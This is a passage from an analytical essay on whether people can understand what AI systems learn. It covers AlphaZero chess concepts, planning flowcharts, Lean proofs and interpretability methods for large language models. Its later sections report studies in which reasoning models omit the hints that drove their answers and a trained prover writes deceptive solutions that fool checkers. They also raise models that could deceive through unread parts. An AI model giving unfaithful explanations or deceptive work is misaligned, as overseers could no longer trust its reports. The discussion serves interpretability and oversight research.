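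The evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts is fairly weak. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a published standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, since eight gains, three ties and two losses with this average imply a standard error of at least 0.3. Even with the larger error, chance is an unlikely explanation for the gain, but the new puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned only to expect strange moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think players this experienced are less susceptible to it.

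A control group that studied AlphaZero's play in random positions, instead of examples of a concept, could have settled this. The researchers made that comparison with their student networks, and networks trained on one concept's examples also improved on random positions. The grandmasters' improvement may also have been general. The researchers call their result a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger study.

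### Flowcharts for planning

Teaching is easier to test when a computer can calculate the best strategy exactly. *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2020) used a game in which a monkey climbs a tree by one of six paths and gains or loses money at each of three steps. The player can't see the 12 amounts at first but can pay $1 to reveal any one of them. A good player finds a profitable path without spending too much on reveals.

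Their program, AI-Interpret, starts from 64 recorded games in which a computer followed the optimal strategy. It sorts these games into groups and looks for a short logical rule that describes as many of them as possible. It can leave out groups that don't fit if the rule still scores well. The researchers then translated the rule by hand into a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. In the version of the game where the last step matters most, players who follow the flowchart reveal amounts at the top of the tree until they find a 48, the highest possible, and then stop.

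The researchers tested three versions of the game on a total of 422 people. The last two columns give median scores for people who played without the flowchart and with it.

| Amounts vary most at... | Optimal strategy | Flowchart followed exactly | People without it | People with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the last step | 39.97 | 39.17 | 33.25 | 36.80 |
| the first step | 30.14 | 28.47 | 22.85 | 24.45 |
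| no particular step | 9.33 | 7.03 | 4.00 | 6.20 |

The improvement in the second row could be due to chance (p = .14), perhaps because most people already look at the first step first. The third version has a more complicated optimal strategy, and making it readable lost about a quarter of the points. In a fourth experiment, people with flowcharts outscored people who got feedback after each round on their first move, except, again, when the first step mattered most.

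People with flowcharts earned bonuses for following them, while the others earned bonuses for their scores. The flowcharts also stayed on the screen. The experiments therefore show that people could follow the strategies, but not that they learned them.

The flowcharts were tedious to use because they only told people whether a step they were considering was a good one. In *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022) replaced them with direct instructions and tested these on more realistic tasks. The advice for choosing a mortgage was to look first at the interest rates furthest in the future. This time, people were free to ignore the advice. Those who saw it chose the cheapest mortgage 80.7% of the time, compared with 46.8% for those who didn't. The researchers had designed the task so that the mortgage with falling rates was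 always the cheapest. Someone who plans to repay the loan in five years would need different advice.

Becker and colleagues say they can't tell whether people understood the strategy or complied with it, and they didn't test anyone after taking the instructions away. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) came closer to Michie's test in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*. Their program improved people's decisions by giving them feedback on how they made them, and the improvement carried over to harder decisions in more complex settings.

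These strategies were new to the participants, but the researchers could easily understand them once a computer had found them. Of these studies, only the AlphaZero study tried to teach the best people in a field something they might not have known.

### Proofs that nobody has to understand

In mathematics, people can be certain of a result that no one understands. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges. The proof relied on computer calculations so extensive that the referees could not fully check them. Hales then led a project, finished in 2014, to write a version that a computer could check step by step.

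Lean is now a widely used proof checker. A Lean proof spells out every step, and a small program accepts it only if each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and whether or not anybody can follow it. A sign error, which a human referee could easily overlook, would normally make a step fail.

The checker guarantees the theorem exactly as written in Lean, which may differ from the theorem people had in mind. Suppose a customer wants a verified sorting program and specifies only that its output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof checker will certify it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Mathematical definitions can cause similar problems. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 for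 natural numbers, because natural numbers are never negative, and a reader who doesn't know this may misread a theorem.

People therefore still have to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. They have to read them carefully because the check does not catch errors in them. The false assumption about stalemate in Shapiro's chess table was an error of this kind.

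Checking a proof also doesn't show people which of its ideas are worth reusing. Lean can confirm that an unfamiliar construction works in one proof, but to use it on another problem, a mathematician has to understand it or ask a model to apply it.

A journal that wanted understanding as well as certainty could require an author to explain each machine-written proof. The old requirement would then apply to the author rather than the program. But an explanation is weak evidence of understanding, since an author can recite a model's script. A test closer to Michie's would check whether colleagues who have heard the explanation can use the method on a new problem.

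### Whether checking is enough

There is a good case for only checking. Once Lean has accepted a proof and people have agreed on what its statement means, understanding the proof adds almost nothing to their certainty. Persuasive wording has no effect on a proof checker, whereas explanations in several experiments made people more likely to accept wrong answers. Teaching is also slow. A specialist who needed a week to master each machine-written proof would take about 19 years to master a thousand, while other programs can build on a checked result immediately. And even after studying AlphaZero's solutions, four of the world's best chess players missed more than half of the new puzzles.

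The choice also matters for AI systems that do research, the subject of *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. Its author, Ross King, worked on the trimethoprim rules that chemists were meant to use, and later on Adam, a robot that did research on yeast genes. Adam expressed competing hypotheses in logic, chose and carried out experiments to distinguish between them, and revised their probabilities. King traces several themes of AI in science to DENDRAL, including producing conclusions that people can interpret, and says they remain central.

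According to King's survey, AlphaFold, a neural network, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Biologists can test these structures in a laboratory and use them without learning why the proteins fold that way. But King does not count prediction alone as science, which also involves choosing questions and forming hypotheses that explain the results. He thinks people are still better than AI systems at recognising important questions. People will find it hard to stay good at this if they don't understand the latest answers, which is a good reason for teaching even when every answer is correct.

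The case for checking also depends on having something to check against:

| Learned result | What people can check it against | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem with a Lean proof | its formal statement | whether the statement means what people intended |
| A rule for a small chess ending | a complete table of outcomes | whether the table's assumptions are right |
| AlphaZero's plan in a full game | further play and search | whether the opponent has a better reply |
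| A predicted protein structure | a laboratory measurement | the structures that nobody has measured |
| A pneumonia patient's risk at home | records of hospital patients | what happens without hospital treatment |

Only the theorem and the small chess ending have both a formal specification and a practical way to check every case. A full game of chess has exact rules, but nobody can calculate every continuation, so the grandmasters' answers were "correct" only in that they matched AlphaZero's. For proteins and patients, no formula defines the right answer, and people have to collect evidence case by case. King points out that nature, unlike a human opponent, isn't trying to deceive anyone, but incomplete records can still mislead, as the Pittsburgh researchers found with asthma.

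People can sometimes write a partial specification for such problems. In Pittsburgh, they could have required that a history of asthma never lower a patient's predicted risk. A computer could then have searched even an opaque model for violations. But someone would have had to think of that condition first.

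## Whether large models can meet the requirement

The Pittsburgh researchers found the asthma rule by reading what a program had learned. There is a serious argument that people can't do this with a large language model:

1. The model holds what it has learned in billions of numbers.
2. Few of these numbers mean anything on their own, because each takes part in many unrelated calculations.
3. Some of what they encode has no human name.
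4. So no person can read the whole model.

At one number per second, reading a model with eight billion parameters would take about 250 years. Length alone doesn't make something unreadable, though, since a reader can look up an encyclopaedia entry and understand it without reading the whole encyclopaedia. The second and third steps are therefore more serious obstacles than the first. Researchers have tried to overcome them by constraining the model during training, searching a finished model for structure, and asking the model to explain itself.

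### Transformers that convert into programs

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Components called attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, and other layers then process each list separately. In an ordinary transformer, all the components add their results to the same lists, so different pieces of information overlap.

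*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) prevented the overlap by giving each token a fixed set of separate variables. Each basic attention head reads only a few chosen variables, copies from exactly one other token, and stores the result in its own new variable. After training, software converts the network into a Python program that gives identical outputs.

In one toy task, the input is a sequence such as "a1b2b2a", and the right answer is 1, the number that followed "a" earlier. The network learned to do this with two attention heads, which amount to:

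```
at every position:
    previous = the token one place to the left
at the final letter:
    find the nearest position where "previous" is the same letter
    output the token at that position
```

Anyone can read this program and apply it mentally. The method also did well on seven small algorithmic tasks, with accuracy above 99% on five, 98.4% on another and 75.7% on the hardest. But the inputs in these tasks had at most 16 symbols. With longer inputs and more kinds of symbol, the programs were more than 50 percentage points less accurate than ordinary transformers in the hardest setting.

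The programs also became harder to read. One that sorts up to eight symbols has about 300 lines, not counting the weights of its final step, whereas DreamCoder's sorting program needed only five function calls. One of its attention heads looks for a 1 near the beginning of the output and a 4 near the end, and other heads contribute similar hints. A person could check every line without seeing why the result is sorted. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their programs can be "complicated and non-intuitive".

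*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tightened the constraints to get shorter programs. Each variable is a single number and each arithmetic unit normally takes two inputs, so PySR can usually find an exact formula for what the unit does. The tasks are still small and algorithmic.

### Networks made mostly of zeros

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried a looser constraint on models that predict Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each unit connects to only a few others.

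They tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each choice, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected units, that could still make it. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text.

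Reading a circuit also exposed an error. Another task was to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model does this by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give 0.02, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The researchers therefore expected the model to close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

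This is good evidence that a readable circuit can help people find faults they might not have thought to test for. But Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Their models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, and they conclude that training frontier models this way will be infeasible.

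Even these models are mostly unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, and the researchers tested the rule on new text. The rule had to account for at least three-quarters of the weight's effect while applying to no more than half of all positions.

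| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
| A sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| An ordinary model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but about 85% of the sampled nonzero weights in the best model had no reliable rule. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

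### A language model with named concepts

The company Guide Labs constrained only the last step of its model, Steerling-8B, which has eight billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe a concept bottleneck, a layer that rewrites the model's internal state as a sum of concepts just before it chooses a word. The score of each possible word is then exactly

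score = contributions of named concepts + contributions of unnamed concepts + remainder.

A user can see which concepts raised a word's score and by how much, and can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model. The model also identifies the input words that mattered and training passages similar to its output, though similarity doesn't show that those passages caused the output.

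A list of concepts for everything a language model discusses is more than people could write by hand, so a language model wrote it. The model first attached about 500 million tags to 44 million short passages. Software then grouped the distinct tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded the incoherent clusters. A language model named the remaining clusters and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts.

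This constraint carries a much smaller penalty than sparsity. On average, Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of open models of similar size that were trained with two to 16 times as much computing. In experiments with models of different sizes, the penalty from the bottleneck did not grow as the models got larger.

The constraint has little downside in large part because it covers so little of the model. A user can see that the concept "state elections" raised the score of a word, but not how the model's billions of parameters detected that concept. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim the whole model is understandable.

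A name can also be incomplete. A variable labelled "sports" might carry hidden information about gender, which people who trusted the label would miss. Unnamed concepts also far outnumber named ones. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that designers add unnamed concepts because a model that can use only predefined ones may discard information it needs and become less accurate. Adding them avoids this loss but leaves part of each decision unreadable.

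*Concept Layers* (2025) describes a way to insert readable concepts into an existing language model and reports that this maintains the model's performance. *From Found to Designed* (2026) argues that concepts should be as basic a design choice for language models as attention or how text is divided into tokens. This would revive the old interest in designing for understanding, but it is weaker than a design requirement because a developer could consider named concepts and decide not to use them.

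### Recovering features and circuits

Most of this research starts from a finished model. The best-known method is dictionary learning, which is meant to separate the overlapping information in a layer. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns a large dictionary of patterns, or features, and rewrites each internal state of the model as a sum of a few of them. Some features match recognisable subjects, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

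Researchers can measure how much a dictionary captures by replacing the layer's real state with the sum of features and checking how much worse the model predicts text. When they did this to one layer of GPT-4, using a dictionary of 16 million features, the model performed about as well as it would have with only 10% of its training. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure for comparison with its own results. The last 90% of training usually brings fairly small improvements, so the damage is less severe than the figure makes it sound. But the test replaced only one layer, and reading the whole model would mean replacing all of them.

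Madsen and colleagues, who offer a rival approach, add that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features. Random dictionaries of features also do as well as trained ones on some tests. If so, a dictionary may be a convenient description of the model rather than a list of the parts it uses.

Circuit tracing connects features across layers to show how a model reached an output. According to Gao and colleagues, a 2025 version of the method works for a variety of behaviours in commercial models, but doesn't fully explain why attention heads copy from one token and not another. Researchers also have to trace each prompt separately to get a clear picture. So circuit tracing can partly explain one decision, but it doesn't give people a general account of what the model would do with other inputs.

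Bushnaq and colleagues, most of whose core team work at the company Goodfire, split each table of a model's weights into simple pieces that add up to the original. Their method tries to ensure that each prediction needs only a few pieces, and that removing any combination of the others doesn't change it. In a small language model with 67 million parameters, they found 9,972 pieces in use, of which about 205 mattered at any one token. They understood some pieces well enough to edit the model's predictions about emotions by hand.

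Someone who spent a minute on each piece could look at them all in about four working weeks. That would be a big improvement on examining 67 million numbers if the pieces fully explained the model's behavior. But with only the relevant pieces switched on, the model performed as if it had received 8% to 12% of its training. When the researchers removed random amounts of the supposedly irrelevant pieces instead, it performed as if it had received 27%. When a program searched long enough for the most damaging combination of irrelevant pieces to remove, the model's predictions changed completely. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect resistance to such searches would not be desirable, but this result shows that the supposedly irrelevant pieces can matter together.

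### Ordinary transformers as short programs

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extracted programs from small transformers without special constraints. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. The method translates the whole network into a RASP program, which can be enormous, and then removes as much as it can while still matching the network on at least 90% of inputs.

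One four-layer network had learned to find the most frequent character in a string. Its full translation had 16,201,616 lines, which the method reduced to three that count how often each character occurs and choose the most frequent one. There can therefore be much less to understand in a network than its number of parameters suggests.

Whether the method worked depended on what the network had learned. The researchers trained networks on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. For eight of 11 algorithmic tasks, they found networks that handled the longer strings, and they extracted short programs from those networks. Extraction failed for the other three tasks, for which they found no such networks. Among networks trained to recognise patterns in strings, extraction succeeded for nine of the 14 that handled longer strings and for none of the three that did not.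 A network that has learned a general method seems easier to interpret than one that relies on special cases.

*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) covers larger models, including one with three billion parameters. A language model examined which tokens each attention head copies from and wrote a Python program to predict this. Replacing a quarter of the heads' copying patterns with these programs raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%.

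Many of the attention heads that are easiest to imitate do very little, so readable programs for a quarter of the heads explain less of the model than that share suggests. In one model, switching off up to about a quarter of the heads did no more harm than replacing them with programs. The programs also predict only where a head copies from, while the original network still determines what it copies and how later layers use it.

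### Whether anyone could read a whole model

Researchers disagree about how far these methods can go. Hayes and colleagues see their programs as a step towards "symbolic transparency in neural models". Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott took the opposite view in a May 2025 essay, *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*. Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and use them to learn what to look for in larger ones. But they admit that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Huang and colleagues think parts of a language model might reduce to a simple program, but the whole model is unlikely to because its training data are so varied.

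I find this last position the most plausible. Counting characters has a short description, so a large network that does it contains a lot of redundancy. A list of the capitals of 200 countries can't be shortened in the same way, because each one is a separate fact. A language model has learned a vast number of such facts, along with exceptions to grammar and habits of style, and no notation will make them fit on a few pages. People might still be able to look up any one of them, as they do in an encyclopaedia, if the entries were reliable. No method so far provides reliable entries of this kind for a large model.

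### Asking the model

People can question a model instead of reading it. Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera (2022) motivate *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* with Michie's story about Thompson's chess table. Michie imagined two supervisors of an automated factory who see the system do something as strange as moving the rook away from the king. They ask the system whether this is a malfunction, and it keeps giving the same answer.

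Srinivasan and his co-authors want information to pass both ways between people and machines, and propose a test for each direction. If a machine performs better when a person gives it knowledge, the knowledge was intelligible to the machine. In one set of experiments they cite, adding about 100 chemical definitions improved one type of neural network on 71 of 73 data sets and another type on 63. In the other direction, if a person refutes the machine's explanation, the explanation was intelligible to the person.

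For oversight, refuting an explanation is a sensible sign of understanding it, since an overseer's job is to find errors. The sign is not quite sufficient, because someone can also reject an explanation they have misread. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* develops the idea into a protocol in which either side can reject what the other proposes.

Language models make such conversations much easier. In 2025, Been Kim and colleagues proposed "agentic interpretability", in which a model works out what the user already understands and actively helps the user form a better picture of the model. They hope this could teach people concepts they don't yet have, which is close to Michie's highest grade of learning. They concede that the approach may sacrifice completeness, and that it suits high-stakes cases less well if the model might be deceptive. In the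 2025 teaching trial on electrical circuits, explanations written by language models did not improve people's scores. Those explanations were fixed texts, though, and a tutor that answers questions might do better.

The main objection is that a model's fluent explanation may not match the computation behind its answer. Madsen and colleagues point out that nothing in standard training makes the two match. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether written reasoning reveals what influenced an answer by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's only 39%. The rates for current models may differ, but the experiment shows that reasoning can look complete while leaving out what decided the answer.

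Developers can train models to write reasoning that is easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), OpenAI researchers trained one model to write correct solutions to school mathematics problems that a smaller model would accept, and wrong ones that would fool it. The smaller model learned to tell them apart. As training went on, people with limited time became better at checking the correct solutions but worse at spotting the errors in the deceptive ones. Training a model only to get the right answers could make its solutions harder to follow.

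Whether a model's written reasoning has to match its computation depends on what people want to check. They can judge a mathematical solution by its steps, so it doesn't matter how the model found them. But when a bank uses a model to refuse a loan, the written reasons might justify the refusal even though the model actually based its decision on the applicant's postcode. People who oversee such decisions need to know what caused them, and an explanation can be easy to check without showing this.

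### Requiring only part of a model to be readable

Measured against the four demands, these approaches give very uneven results:

| Approach | Explains one decision | People can read everything learned | People can apply it mentally | Teaches people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformers converted into programs | yes | if the program is short | if the program is very short | untested |
| Weight-sparse models | for simple tasks | no | smallest circuits, perhaps | untested |
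| Steerling-8B | last step only | no | no | untested |
| Features and circuits from finished models | partly | no | no | perhaps, with AlphaZero's chess concepts |
| Conversation with a model | plausibly, but perhaps wrongly | no | no | no gain in the 2025 trial |

None of the large models discussed here comes close to letting people read everything it has learned, so requiring that would effectively ban them. A requirement could instead apply only to the part of a system that makes a particular kind of decision.

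The simplest way to use a language model under this requirement is to keep it out of the final decision. If people applied for loans by letter, a language model could fill in a form with each applicant's income, debts and years of employment, and the lender could then decide using a short scorecard. The requirement would apply only to the scorecard. Nobody would need to understand the language model, because applicants could compare the form with their letter and correct any errors in the form.

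This works when people can verify the entries on the form. It would fail if one entry were "trustworthiness", because the language model would then be making the real decision when it filled in that entry. The rules distilled from language models for detecting spam and sarcasm had a similar weakness, since a reader couldn't tell from a variable's name when the variable applied. The lender would also lose any useful information in the letter that didn't fit on the form.

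Some important behaviour has no such form. Gao and colleagues suggest studying narrow but important behaviours of a large model, such as deception or refusing requests, by training a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the internal states of the two. In a first test, they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a piece of text and translated the change into an ordinary four-layer model, which became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect.

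This shows that the readable model learned something that influences the ordinary one. Meeting a safety requirement would also take evidence that nothing else in the large model can produce the behaviour. A circuit that explains most cases of deception would be useful for research, but the model could still deceive people through a part that nobody had read.

Another partial requirement would be that every decision pass through named concepts, as some of Steerling-8B's calculations do. This resembles structured induction, except that a language model names the concepts instead of an expert. But each of Shapiro's chess concepts had its own small decision tree, so a reader could see how the program decided whether the concept applied. Steerling's concepts have names and descriptions, but the calculation behind each one is opaque.

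The names also need better testing. A language model rated, from 1 to 5, how relevant each concept on the list was to passages associated with it. The average rating was 3.5, and 98% of ratings were at least 2, meaning the concept was at least minimally present. These ratings measure how well the labels fit the text, but a label can fit well even if the trained model's variable of the same name also carries other information.

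People could look for a concept's mistakes, as Shapiro's experts did, by searching for texts that activate "sports" but have nothing to do with sport, or by changing an athlete's gender and seeing whether the variable changes. At ten minutes per concept, one person working full-time would need about three years to test all 33,732. A company that trains large models could afford that, but it would still need to limit how much the unnamed concepts could contribute to a decision.
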